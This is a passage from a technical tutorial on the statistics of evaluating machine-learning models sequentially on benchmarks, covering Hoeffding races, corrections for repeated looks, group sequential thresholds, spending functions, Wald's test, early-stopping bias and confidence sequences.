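| 50 | over 100% | 92% | 32.0% |
| 100 | over 100% | 99.4% | 37.4% |

The actual error rates are much lower than they would be if the looks were independent, because successive looks share most of their data. At the tenth look, 90% of the items were already included at the ninth, and the two results have a correlation of √0.9, or 0.95. Each extra look therefore raises the error rate, but by less than the one before.

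Correcting for the number of models does not solve this problem. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models on 2,000 items. At each of 200 equally spaced looks, they applied Holm's procedure to all 30 ordered pairs of models and converted the results into a range of possible ranks for each model. At a nominal error level of 5%, at least one statement about the ranks was false at some look in 30% of runs with an exact paired test and in 51% with a normal approximation. With a single look planned in advance, the error rates were only 3.3% and 3.6%. The normal approximation probably did worse over repeated looks because it is poor early on, when the models have disagreed on only a few items.

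Six exact ties are the worst case because every declared difference is then false. When only the pairs at ranks 1 and 3 were tied, the error rates fell to 9.7% and 18%. With no exact ties but gaps of 0.4 points between models, the rates were 4.6% and 11.7%. Repeated looks therefore cause the most errors when models are close, which is also when an evaluator is most tempted to keep looking.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

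The evaluator in Hsu and Shekhar's description doesn't favour any model and stops only because the estimate looks precise. Stopping for this reason is harmless with Hoeffding's interval, because the half-width depends only on the number of items. The evaluator can calculate in advance how many items will bring the half-width down to 3 points, so the scores don't affect the sample size.

The half-width of the normal interval depends on the score. An evaluator might test a model whose population accuracy is 95%, check the interval after every item from the 50th onward, and stop once the half-width is 3 points or less. With probability 7.7%, the model gets the first 50 items right. The interval then has zero width, so the evaluator stops and reports an accuracy of 100%. With probability 9.4%, the model makes one error in the first 50 items and no other by the 65th. The evaluator then stops at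 the 65th item with an interval that starts at 95.5%, which also misses the true value. These two cases alone bring the chance of missing the true accuracy to 17%, because a lucky run raises the score and narrows the interval at the same time.

A Wilson interval would be less vulnerable because its width doesn't shrink to zero when the score is perfect. But its width still depends on the score, so its usual coverage isn't guaranteed under this stopping rule.

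### Why an unlimited number of looks always produces an error

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the problem as a random walk. Start at zero, move up by ½ each time model A wins a disagreement and down by ½ each time model B does. If the models are equally accurate, the walk is fair. For one fixed number of steps n, Hoeffding's inequality limits how high it is likely to be:

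P(Sₙ ≥ √(n ln(1/α)/2)) ≤ α,

where Sₙ is the position after n steps. With α = 0.05 the limit is cautious, and at any one large n only about 0.7% of fair walks lie above it. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found that about 25% of 1,000 simulated fair walks crossed it at some point before 100,000 steps. None crossed the higher boundary that they had designed for an unlimited number of looks.

With unlimited steps, every walk eventually crosses the fixed-sample limit. If we check only after 100 steps, 10,000 steps, a million steps and so on, each check uses a hundred times as much data as the one before. The new steps far outnumber the old ones, so consecutive results are almost independent (their correlation is 0.1). Each check has roughly the same small chance of a false alarm, so with enough checks, one will eventually occur. A stricter limit, such as a 99.9% interval's, lowers the chance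 at each check and delays the crossing but can't prevent it.

The law of the iterated logarithm, which goes back to Aleksandr Khinchin and Andrey Kolmogorov, describes how far the walk strays. If each step has mean 0 and variance 1, then with probability 1

lim sup Sₙ / √(2n ln ln n) = 1.

The "lim sup" is the highest level that the ratio keeps returning to, however large n gets. A fixed-sample limit allows a deviation of a constant number of standard errors, and the standard error of Sₙ is √n. The walk keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors from zero, which grows without bound and so eventually exceeds any constant. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that a walk is certain to cross any boundary that keeps dropping below some fixed multiple of √n.

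The expression √(2 ln ln n) grows extremely slowly. It is 1.97 at n = 1,000 and 2.29 at a million, and reaches 3 only at about 10³⁹. An individual walk can exceed these values much earlier, but the law does not give the probability of that within a few thousand items. For an actual benchmark, the 37% after 100 looks and the 25% before 100,000 steps are more informative than the eventual certainty.

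A test set of n items also allows at most n different sample sizes, so the union bound becomes usable again. It can be applied with the same error level for every interval as long as the number of intervals is finite.

### A race between models

Oded Maron and Andrew Moore used the union bound in this way to save computation. They were choosing among many versions of a method that predicts a new case from the most similar stored cases. The versions differed in how many of these neighbours they used, how they weighted them, and whether they averaged the neighbours' values or fitted a line through them. Maron and Moore tested a version by hiding one stored case at a time and predicting it from the rest. Testing 95 versions on all 972 cases takes 92,340 predictions, most of them for versions that are clearly poor after the first few dozen cases.

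Maron and Moore (1993), in *Hoeffding Races*, proposed to test all the models side by side and drop the losers along the way:

1. Pick a test item at random and run every remaining model on it.
2. Update each model's average error.
3. Calculate Hoeffding's interval around each average, using the number of items so far.
4. Find the model whose interval has the lowest upper end, and drop every model whose lower end is above it. Even the best plausible error rate of a dropped model is worse than the worst plausible error rate of the leader.
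5. Continue until one model is left, the items run out, or the intervals are as narrow as desired.

The random order in the first step is essential. If a benchmark stores its items by subject and the evaluator scores them in that order, the average after 200 items measures accuracy on only the first subjects, and no confidence interval corrects for that.

As described so far, the race has the same flaw as the laboratories' practice of stopping at the first significant difference. Maron and Moore acknowledge this, writing that "the careful reader" would have noticed that the stated confidence is incorrect. An error level of 0.01 applies to one model's interval at one step. A full race with 95 models and 972 items can involve 92,340 intervals, and an average of up to 923 of them could be wrong without violating that error level. A single wrong interval at an unlucky moment can permanently eliminate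 the best model.

### Making every interval hold at every step

The repair starts with a stricter condition than the race needs. Maron and Moore call the race correct only if every model's interval contains its true error rate at every step. If this holds, the race can't drop the best model. The lower end of the best model's interval is at most its true error rate, which is at most the leader's true error rate, which is at most the upper end of the leader's interval. The best model's lower end therefore never rises above the leader's upper end.

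Let δ be the error level of one interval at one step, and suppose there are m models and n items. By the union bound, the probability that a given model's interval is wrong at any of the n steps is at most nδ. Adding this up over the m models, the probability that any interval is wrong at any step is at most nmδ. Setting nmδ = α gives each interval an error level of

δ = α/(nm).

After t items, Hoeffding's half-width for 0/1 errors at level δ is √(ln(2/δ)/(2t)). Substituting the new value of δ gives

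ε(t) = √(ln(2nm/α) / (2t)).

The t in the denominator grows as the race goes on, while the n inside the logarithm is the total number of items and stays fixed. The half-width is B times as large if errors range from 0 to B instead of 0 to 1.

A draft of *The Racing Algorithm*, Maron and Moore's later, longer paper on the method (1997), omits the 2 from the denominator of this formula. The resulting intervals would still be valid, but they are wider than necessary by a factor of √2. The 2 comes from Hoeffding's inequality and does not depend on the error level. Zhao and colleagues also keep it when they apply a union bound over time.

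For 95 models, 972 items and α = 0.01, ln(2nm/α) is 16.7, compared with 5.3 for a single interval. The resulting half-widths, in percentage points, are:

| Items so far | Uncorrected | Corrected | Observed gap needed to drop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±16.3 | ±28.9 | 57.8 |
| 400 | ±8.1 | ±14.5 | 28.9 |
| 972 | ±5.2 | ±9.3 | 18.6 |

The last column is twice the corrected half-width, which is how far apart two scores must be for their intervals to stop overlapping. On all 972 items, the draft's formula would give ±13.1 points instead of ±9.3.

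With probability at least 1 − α, the corrected intervals contain every model's true accuracy at every step. The evaluator can therefore stop at any step for any reason, and the guarantee still applies to the leading model's interval, provided all m models were fixed before testing began.

One can also combine a model's intervals from different steps. Suppose a model's error rate is 30% after 400 items, with an interval from 15.5% to 44.5%, and 33% after 500 items, with an interval from 20.1% to 45.9%. If both intervals contain the true error rate, it lies in their overlap, from 20.1% to 44.5%. *The Racing Algorithm* uses this overlap to prevent an interval from widening at either end after a bad run of items. Doing the same with uncorrected intervals would reduce coverage, because the overlap contains the true error rate only if both intervals do.

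### What the correction costs

Maron and Moore write that the correction increases the half-width only "by a constant factor". Within one race this is true. With the figures above, the corrected interval is 1.78 times as wide as the uncorrected one at every step. Between races the factor varies, because it equals

√(ln(2nm/α) / ln(2/α)),

which grows with the number of models and items. At α = 0.01 it is 1.90 if nm is a million and 2.2 if nm is a billion. Calling it constant is therefore wrong in principle but a fair description in practice. The cost is easier to feel in items, whose number grows with the logarithm itself. Reaching a given half-width takes 3.2 times as many items as without the correction in the example with 95 models, and 4.9 times as many when nm is a billion.

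On 972 items the uncorrected half-width is 5.2 points. Correcting only for the number of models, with a single look at the end, raises it to 7.1. Correcting only for a look after every item, with one model, raises it to 7.9. Correcting for both raises it to 9.3, which is less than double the uncorrected half-width even though the correction covers 95 × 972 intervals. For the twenty models on 1,000 items at α = 0.05, the half-width rises from 5.8 points with a single look to 8.2 if the laboratory looks after every item.

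The more serious limitation is that the race needs a large gap between models before it can drop one. With twenty models whose scores are within 2 points of one another, it would need about 90,000 items to drop the worst, which is more than almost any benchmark has. The correction accounts for only part of that number. It is also high because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, and because comparing two separate intervals ignores that both models answered the same items.

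*The Racing Algorithm* calls the bound "extremely pessimistic" and attributes this to an assumption of independence, both between models and between a model's error after n items and after n + 1. But the proof does not assume independence. Like Bonferroni's correction, it combines the intervals only through the union bound, which the same draft states for any events.

Dependence does make the union bound pessimistic. A model's averages after 500 and 501 items are nearly equal, yet the union bound counts them as two separate chances of error. In the table of repeated looks, the actual risk of error for ten looks at the 5% level is 19.4%, while the union bound gives 50% and independence would give 40%. Ludbrook says that a correction based on Armitage and McPherson's calculations also assumes independent looks, but those calculations follow a running total, and independent looks would have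 produced the 40%.

Independence between items matters because each interval must still be valid on its own. Grouped questions aren't independent, and a smaller error level doesn't correct for that.

### What racing saved

Maron and Moore tried the method on six problems, counting one prediction by one model on one case as a query:

| Problem | Cases | Models | Queries without racing | Queries with racing | Models left | Times fewer queries |
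|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot juggling | 972 | 95 | 92,340 | 15,637 | 6 | 5.91 |
| Protein structure | 4,965 | 95 | 471,675 | 349,405 | 60 | 1.35 |
| Building energy use | 2,444 | 189 | 461,916 | 121,400 | 40 | 3.80 |
| Electricity pricing | 210 | 95 | 19,950 | 13,119 | 48 | 1.52 |
| Pool-ball collisions | 259 | 95 | 24,605 | 22,095 | 75 | 1.11 |
| Artificial data with jumps | 500 | 95 | 47,500 | 25,144 | 29 | 1.89 |

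The number of queries a race saves depends mainly on how many models are clearly bad. In the juggling problem, the six survivors account for about 5,800 of the queries, so the race eliminated the other 89 models after an average of 110 cases. In the pool problem, most of the models were about equally good, and 75 of 95 remained at the end. A race can't use more queries than full testing, but it saves almost none when the models perform similarly.

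The juggling result doesn't carry over directly to test accuracy, because the juggling models predicted numbers and the size of each error mattered. With 0/1 errors, the corrected intervals would eliminate a model after 110 cases only if it trailed the leader by 55 points. The protein problem, in which each prediction is one of three classes, is closer to a typical benchmark. The race on that problem saved 26% of the queries. By its end the corrected half-width would be 4.3 points, so only models that trailed by more than 8.6 points would have to be eliminated. In a later application to brain scans, which labeled each point as one of four types of tissue or fluid, racing saved 31% of the queries and hundreds of hours of computing time.

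In all six problems, the surviving models included the one that full testing would have picked. This is weak evidence for the guarantee, since a race that keeps 60 or 75 of 95 models is unlikely to eliminate the best one. The error level used in the experiments is also unclear. *Hoeffding Races* gives 0.01 as the level for the whole race, while the draft of *The Racing Algorithm* reports the same query counts but uses the symbol for a single interval's error level when it gives the 0.01. If the draft is right, the races ran without the correction and the proof doesn't apply to them.

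Hoeffding's inequality requires a limit B on the largest possible error, which was not known in advance for problems with numerical predictions. Maron and Moore estimated B during the race by adding a few standard deviations to the average error, and they started dropping models only after about 30 cases to let the estimate settle. If the estimate is too low, the intervals are too narrow and the proof no longer applies. For right-or-wrong answers, B is 1 and doesn't need to be estimated.

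*The Racing Algorithm* defines a model's "true" error as its average error over all the test cases, so the best model in the proof is the one with the best score on the full test set, not necessarily the one with the highest population accuracy. The same formula works for population accuracy if the items are independent draws from the population.

### Faster races without a guarantee

*The Racing Algorithm* adds two changes that make the races much shorter. The first assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and drops a model when the calculated probability that it is better than some rival falls below a threshold. The second, which Maron and Moore call blocking, applies this rule to the paired differences between models, so a case that is hard for every model no longer adds noise. With both changes, the juggling problem took about 1,800 queries instead of 15,637, and the protein problem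 took about 4,400 instead of 349,405. The selected models were nearly as good as the best ones, and the largest loss was 0.05 standard deviations of the quantity to be predicted.

Maron and Moore acknowledge that these faster races have no proof of correctness and sometimes discard good models early, especially when the errors are not normally distributed. Repeated testing is another reason to expect such mistakes. The blocked rule starts from no prior knowledge about the average difference, so it is roughly an ordinary t-test after every case, with the same threshold each time and no correction for the number of tests. The protein race ended after an average of only 47 cases per model, when a lucky or unlucky start still has a large influence.

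Blocking alone would not have helped the original race with 0/1 errors. Hoeffding's half-width doubles for a paired difference, so the observed gap must be just as large as for two separate intervals not to overlap. Pairing helps only with a method that uses the small variance of the differences.

A simpler way to narrow the intervals is to check them less often. If the race with 95 models drops candidates only after every 100 items and once more at the end, it calculates at most 950 intervals instead of 92,340. The half-width on all 972 items then falls from 9.3 to 7.9 points, but some poor models run for up to 99 items longer than necessary.

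## Corrections for a planned number of looks

In a race that checks its intervals after every item, each look counts as a separate chance of error, even though neighbouring looks share nearly all their data. An evaluator who plans only a few looks can calculate how much data the looks share and correct only as much as necessary. This method, group sequential testing, comes from clinical trials, where a committee examines the results after each group of patients and may stop the trial. In model evaluation, the groups are batches of test items.

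### How closely successive looks agree

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on 5,000 items and looks at the results after every 1,000. Let Sₙ be the sum of the paired differences after n items, which is model A's lead in correct answers. If each difference has variance σ², the lead in standard errors is Zₙ = Sₙ/(σ√n). When the models are equally accurate, Zₙ is approximately standard normal at every look.

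The lead after N items is the lead after n items plus the contribution of the items in between, which is independent of what came before. The covariance of Sₙ and S_N is therefore just the variance of Sₙ, or nσ², and the correlation between the two looks is

nσ² / (σ√n × σ√N) = √(n/N).

The test statistics at 1,000 and 2,000 items have a correlation of 0.71, and those at 4,000 and 5,000 items have a correlation of 0.89. Lewis (2023), in *An introduction to group sequential methods*, notes that this pattern holds approximately for a very wide range of test statistics, but that the approximation may be poor when little data has been collected.

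Once the correlations are known, a computer can calculate the probability of crossing a threshold at one or more looks. It starts with the distribution of the lead at the first look, removes the runs that have crossed, adds the next batch's random variation to the rest, and counts the crossings again. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, slides from a University of Washington course, gives a total error rate of 3.3% for five equally spaced looks at the 1% level. Bonferroni's correction uses that 1% level to keep the total at or below 5%, so the actual rate is about a third lower than the limit.

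### Pocock's thresholds and O'Brien and Fleming's

In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look and lowering it until the total error rate is exactly α. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of the look. For five looks and a two-sided error level of 5%, the lead must reach the following number of standard errors (the equivalent p-value is in brackets):

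| Items | Bonferroni | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.58 (1%) | 2.41 (1.6%) | 4.56 (0.0005%) |
| 2,000 | 2.58 (1%) | 2.41 (1.6%) | 3.23 (0.13%) |
| 3,000 | 2.58 (1%) | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.63 (0.84%) |
| 4,000 | 2.58 (1%) | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.28 (2.3%) |
| 5,000 | 2.58 (1%) | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.04 (4.1%) |

O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds require the same lead, counted in items, at every look. This is because the standard error of the lead at look k grows in proportion to √k, while the threshold, measured in standard errors, shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. If two models disagree on 10% of the items, one must lead by about 46 items, whether after 1,000 items or after 5,000. Pocock's rule requires a lead of about 24 items at the first look and 54 at the last.

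Pocock's rule therefore stops sooner when the difference is large, but makes a small difference harder to establish at the end. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a biostatistics course text, gives figures for three looks and a 90% chance of detecting a given difference. Compared with a single test at the end, Pocock's rule needs up to 15% more data and O'Brien and Fleming's up to 1.6% more. If the difference is as large as planned for, Pocock's rule stops on average after 72% of the single test's data, and O'Brien and Fleming's after 80%. A benchmark can't grow by 15% on request, so using Pocock's rule there lowers the chance of detecting a real difference. Under the rule, a final p-value of 0.03 may also not be significant, even though it would have been if nobody had looked earlier. SISCER reports that Pocock himself recommends against the procedure.

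A cruder rule, named after John Haybittle and Richard Peto, needs no joint distribution. In the version that relies on the union bound, the evaluator uses a p-value threshold of 0.001 at each of the four interim looks and 0.046 at the last, which adds up to 0.05. The rule works at any spacing of the looks and with any valid test, and it suits small test sets because the test can be exact. Its weakness is that the threshold drops suddenly at the last look, from 3.29 standard errors to 2.0. A model could lead by 3.2 standard errors at the fourth look without being declared better, lose some of that lead, and then be declared better at the fifth with 2.1. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds fall as steeply as possible without allowing this.

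### A lead that disappears

Suppose that in the comparison on 5,000 items, the models disagree on 100 items in every 1,000. The table counts the items that only one of them got right.

| Items | Only A right | Only B right | A's lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56 | 44 | 12 | 1.20 |
| 2,000 | 115 | 85 | 30 | 2.12 |
| 3,000 | 168 | 132 | 36 | 2.08 |
| 4,000 | 216 | 184 | 32 | 1.60 |
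| 5,000 | 266 | 234 | 32 | 1.43 |

If the models are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the correct one in any disagreement, so the standard error of the lead is the square root of the number of disagreements. At 2,000 items there are 200 disagreements, so the standard error is √200, or 14.1, and a lead of 30 is 2.12 standard errors.

An evaluator who uses the ordinary threshold of 1.96 stops at this point and reports that A is better by 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.9. Under Pocock's rule the threshold is 2.41 and the interval at the same look runs from −0.2 to 3.2, so the evaluation continues, as it does under O'Brien and Fleming's rule. By 5,000 items the observed difference has shrunk to 0.6 points and O'Brien and Fleming's interval runs from −0.3 to 1.6, so the corrected evaluation ends with neither model shown to be better.

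The correction used can also decide the outcome, so an evaluator has to choose it before the first look. If A had been 36 items ahead after 2,000 (118 to 82), its lead of 2.55 standard errors would have ended the test under Pocock's rule but not under the other two in the first table. If A had finished 48 items ahead after 5,000 without crossing a threshold earlier, its lead of 2.15 standard errors would have been significant only under O'Brien and Fleming's rule.

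### Looks at irregular times

Both sets of thresholds assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks, which is hard to arrange. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes a trial of a beta blocker in 3,837 heart-attack patients. The monitoring board planned seven meetings and used O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds. It stopped the trial almost a year early, at the sixth meeting, when the result reached 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23. But the meetings had followed the calendar, so the number of deaths between them varied, and critics asked what the board would have done if it had wanted an extra meeting.

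These questions led Gordon Lan and David DeMets to develop a more flexible method, which they published in 1983. Instead of fixing the thresholds, the evaluator fixes a *spending function* α(t), which states how much of the permitted error may be used up by the time a fraction t of the data is in. It starts at 0 and reaches α at t = 1. For a total of 5%, a function that closely imitates O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds is

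α(t) = 4 × (1 − Φ(2.24/√t)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. One that imitates Pocock's is α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t). After a fifth of the data, the first has spent almost nothing and the second about 1.5 percentage points.

SISCER works through a case with looks at 29%, 55% and 100% of the data, which on 5,000 items would be after 1,450, 2,750 and 5,000. With the O'Brien–Fleming type of function:

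1. By the first look the function permits an error of 0.006%, which gives a threshold of 4.00.
2. By the second it permits 0.5% in total. The threshold that brings the probability of having crossed at either look up to 0.5% is 2.81.
3. At the end it permits the full 5%, and the last threshold is 1.97, barely above the ordinary 1.96.

Each threshold depends only on the looks so far, so the evaluator does not need to know when the next look will happen, but does need to know the total amount of data. People running trials often have to estimate this total, but for a test set of independent items, t is the share of items already scored.

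However, the timing of looks must not depend on the results. Someone who sees a lead just below the threshold and looks again 50 items later is choosing the moment when chance is most likely to push the lead over it. DeMets and Lan cite work showing that someone deliberately abusing the method could double the error rate with a badly chosen spending function. With the usual smooth functions, the error rate rose very little, even when researchers more than doubled the frequency of looks after seeing a strong trend. An automated evaluation can keep to a schedule, so there is little reason to let the results affect the timing.

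### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed an older method during the Second World War for inspecting factory output. His sequential probability ratio test lets the evaluator look after every item, without a schedule, but it requires two precise hypotheses. For models A and B, these could be that A wins 50% of the disagreements and that A wins 60%. If the models disagree on 10% of items, 60% means a difference of 2 points. Each disagreement that A wins is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, and each one that B wins is 0.8 times as probable. The evaluator multiplies these ratios and stops when the product leaves a fixed range.

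The range depends on the two error probabilities that the evaluator will accept. If α is the chance of declaring A better when the models are equal, and β is the chance of missing a true 60%, the limits are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, these are 18 and 0.105. In the worked example, the product is 7.4 after 2,000 items, which is within the range, so the test continues. By 5,000 items it has fallen to 0.024, so the test would already have ended in favour of equality.

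Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test when one of the two hypotheses is exactly true. But the evaluator has to choose the difference worth detecting before starting, and the test can take much longer than planned if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. The test also only chooses between two values, so estimating the size of the difference requires a separate calculation.

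### Planned looks on a real leaderboard

Arviv and colleagues applied group sequential testing to the Open VLM Leaderboard, which covers 206 vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) and 31 benchmarks. They list six of those benchmarks as data used, and their experiments draw on about 14,400 items. They started with 600 items and added 100 at a time, which allows up to 139 looks. They corrected the intervals with a Pocock-type spending function.

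Stopping at a half-width of 2.5 points saved 80% of the computation, averaged over the 206 models and ten random seeds. Stopping at 3 points required about 15% of the items, and stopping at 2 points required about 30%.

The saving comes from accepting a wider interval, and the sequential method reduces that saving. An evaluator can work out the sample size for a half-width of 2.5 points beforehand, without any looks. With equal numbers from the six benchmarks, about 1,540 items, or 11% of the total, are enough for an ordinary 95% interval at any accuracy. The sequential method needs 20% because it lets the evaluator stop at any of the 139 looks.

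A correction that allows early stopping is worthwhile when the decision to stop depends on the scores. In one experiment, Arviv and colleagues discarded models that scored below 60 and measured the rest to within 2 points. This took 30% of the items, compared with 50% without the early discards. In another, they compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. The method usually saved at least 60% of the items for pairs more than 2 points apart, but typically needed the whole set for pairs less than 1.2 points apart. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, also finds that how much sequential methods save depends on the difficulty of the comparison.

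Arviv and colleagues also report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 items separated 55%. This is weak evidence about sequential testing, because their method could use up to 14,400 items when needed. They add that users cannot see the fixed sample's failures, but an interval that includes zero would show them.

The 95% confidence applies to each pair separately. Arviv and colleagues do not correct for comparing many models, and 50 models form 1,225 pairs. An evaluator can easily correct for both the number of comparisons and the number of looks by dividing α among the comparisons and then calculating the thresholds for each one at its reduced level. If a laboratory compares five new models with its current one over five looks, each comparison gets an error level of 1%, and Pocock's threshold rises from 2.41 to 2.99. *Multiple Hypothesis Tests Controlling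 Generalized Error Rates for Sequential Data* (2014) shows how to use Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's tests within less conservative procedures for many hypotheses.

Arviv and colleagues write that "a user can stop for any reason" without losing the guarantees, although they also assume a pre-specified number of looks. These statements are compatible because the thresholds limit the probability of an error at any scheduled look. The intervals at all scheduled looks are therefore correct at once with about 95% probability, and the evaluator may stop at any of them for any reason, such as running out of money. The guarantee does not cover looks added to the schedule. For example, a comparison under Pocock's rule might end at its fifth and last planned look, after 5,000 items, with a lead of 2.3 standard errors. If the evaluator then scores another 1,000 items to see whether the lead will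 reach the threshold of 2.41, the sixth look is not covered because the five planned looks have used all the permitted error probability. An unlimited number of looks requires a different kind of interval.

### Why early winners look too good

Even with correct thresholds, the option to stop early makes the reported estimate too high on average. SISCER compares an interim look to having two independent estimates of the same quantity. The evaluator reports the first estimate alone if it is very large and otherwise averages it with the second. The second estimate can therefore offset a first one that is too low, but not one that is very large.

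Suppose A is truly 1 point better than B, the models disagree on 10% of items, and the evaluator uses Pocock's rule with five looks. Stopping after 1,000 items requires an observed difference of at least 2.4 points, so if the evaluator stops then in A's favour, the estimate is more than double the true difference. About 8% of evaluations stop this way, with an average estimate of 2.9 points. O'Brien and Fleming's rule would require a difference of at least 4.6 points at that look, which would almost never occur.

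*Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulated trials with ten looks under Pocock's rule and a true effect of 0.35. The average estimate was 0.53 in the trials that found a significant effect and 0.23 in those that did not. The average over all trials was 0.45, because the underestimates only partly offset the overestimates.

Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, explain that the bias tends to be larger when a trial stops earlier, and also depends on the stopping rule and the true effect. They also cite researchers who consider the bias unimportant in practice. Those researchers argue, among other things, that a summary of many trials should include the ones that stopped early, since excluding them would leave mainly underestimates. This argument doesn't help a reader who sees only the one comparison that stopped early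 and was announced.

Two kinds of adjusted interval address this problem. A *repeated confidence interval* replaces 1.96 with the threshold for the current look, as in the worked example. The estimate at its center is still too high, but the interval is wide enough to keep its guarantee over all looks. The other kind accounts for the stopping rule by ranking the possible outcomes, for example by counting an earlier win as stronger evidence than a later one. It contains every value of the true difference for which the observed outcome would not rank unusually high or low.

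For the variant in which A leads 118 to 82 after 2,000 items and wins under Pocock's rule, the results in percentage points are:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8 | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| Repeated | 1.8 | 0.1 to 3.5 |
| Ranked outcomes | 1.7 | 0.25 to 3.1 |

The estimate of 1.7 is equally likely to be too high or too low under this ranking. The repeated interval is wider than the ranked one but, unlike the ranked one, stays valid if the evaluator ignores the stopping rule.

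Both methods guarantee 95% coverage over all evaluations, but coverage can be much lower among those that stop at the first look. When A is truly 1 point better, the ordinary interval misses the true difference in about a third of the stops at 1,000 items, and Pocock's repeated interval misses it in about a tenth. The distortion is milder when an early stop is likely. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II* (2024) simulated a trial that stopped at its first stage 76% of the time. Among those early stops, the ordinary interval covered the true effect in 96.4% of cases, but was too high whenever it missed. The repeated interval covered it in 99.8% of cases and was 50% wider.

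## Intervals that stay valid at every sample size

An evaluator who has used up the planned looks and wants to score another 1,000 items needs intervals that don't depend on a schedule. A *confidence sequence* has one interval for each sample size, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of them contain the true accuracy. The idea goes back at least to Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins in 1967.

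If θ is the true accuracy and Cₙ is the interval after n items, the guarantee of ordinary 95% intervals is

for every n, P(Cₙ contains θ) ≥ 0.95.

The guarantee of a confidence sequence is

P(Cₙ contains θ for every n) ≥ 0.95.

According to *Confidence Horizons* (2026), the key difference between ordinary confidence intervals and confidence sequences is where "for every n" appears in the guarantee. With ordinary intervals, a different 5% of test sets can mislead the evaluator at each sample size, so the chance of at least one error grows with repeated looks. With a confidence sequence, at most 5% of test sets lead to an error at any sample size.

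### Why any stopping rule is safe

A sequence of 95% intervals keeps its coverage under every stopping rule if and only if, on at least 95% of test sets, every interval in the sequence contains the true accuracy. Zhao and colleagues prove this for random walks, and Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove it in general in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. One direction is immediate, because if every interval contains the true accuracy, so does the one at which the evaluator stops.

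For the other direction, suppose a malicious evaluator knows the true accuracy and stops at the first interval that excludes it. This evaluator reports a wrong interval whenever the sequence contains one, so the probability of a wrong report equals the probability that at least one interval is wrong. Intervals that are safe under every stopping rule must be safe under this one, so that probability can't exceed 5%. Real evaluators don't know the true accuracy, but when two models are equally good, someone who stops as soon as the interval for their difference excludes zero is unknowingly following the same rule.

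The argument for the first direction still holds if the evaluator looks back over a complete run and reports the interval from whichever sample size looks best, instead of deciding as the results arrive. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) need this stronger form in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* because when they stop scoring one program depends on the scores of all the others.

### Spreading the error over all sample sizes

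Maron and Moore's race divides the permitted error equally among its steps, so the number of steps must be known in advance. If there is no fixed last item, the shares must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. For example, the interval after n items can have an error level of α/(2n²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, or about 1.64, these levels add up to about 0.82α. By the union bound, the chance that the interval at any sample size misses the true accuracy is then below α.

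For a one-sided bound, which limits how far the score can be off in one direction only, Hoeffding's half-width has ln(1/α) in place of ln(2/α). With the new error level it becomes

ε(n) = √(ln(2n²/α) / (2n)).

As in the race, the union bound wastes a lot of the permitted error on looks that share nearly all their data. Zhao and colleagues' *adaptive Hoeffding inequality* avoids most of the waste. It can be understood as grouping the sample sizes into blocks, each ending at a size 1.1 times as large as the one before. Hoeffding's bound limits the highest point that a random walk reaches over a stretch as well as its final position, so a whole block costs little more than one look at its end. The 10,000th item falls in about the 97th block, so the union bound has to cover 97 chances of error up to that point instead of 10,000. The half-width is

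ε(n) = √((0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + b) / n),

where b solves 12e^(−1.8b) = α. For α = 0.05, b is 3.04.

The one-sided half-widths at α = 0.05, in percentage points, are:

| Items | One fixed sample size | Adaptive Hoeffding | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 25.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

At 10,000 items, letting the evaluator stop at any time doubles the half-width under the adaptive inequality and nearly triples it under the simple sum. Halving a half-width takes four times as much data, so the increase in items needed is even larger. When the test set has a known size, the adaptive inequality gains little over equal shares, which give a half-width of 2.5 points at the end for one model on exactly 10,000 items. The main benefit of the adaptive inequality is that the evaluator can add more items later.

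### Betting against a hypothesised accuracy

The second construction doesn't add up error probabilities. Suppose someone claims that a model's accuracy is 70%, and a gambler who thinks it is higher starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every item before seeing the answer. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(x − 0.7), where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.15 and a wrong one by 0.65:

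| Item | Answer | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1.15 |
| 2 | right | 1.32 |
| 3 | right | 1.52 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.99 |
| 5 | right | 1.14 |
| 6 | right | 1.31 |

If the accuracy is 70%, the expected multiplier is 0.7 × 1.15 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 1, so the game is fair. It stays fair if the gambler changes λ from item to item, as long as each choice depends only on earlier answers. The gambler must also keep each bet small enough that the wealth can't become negative.

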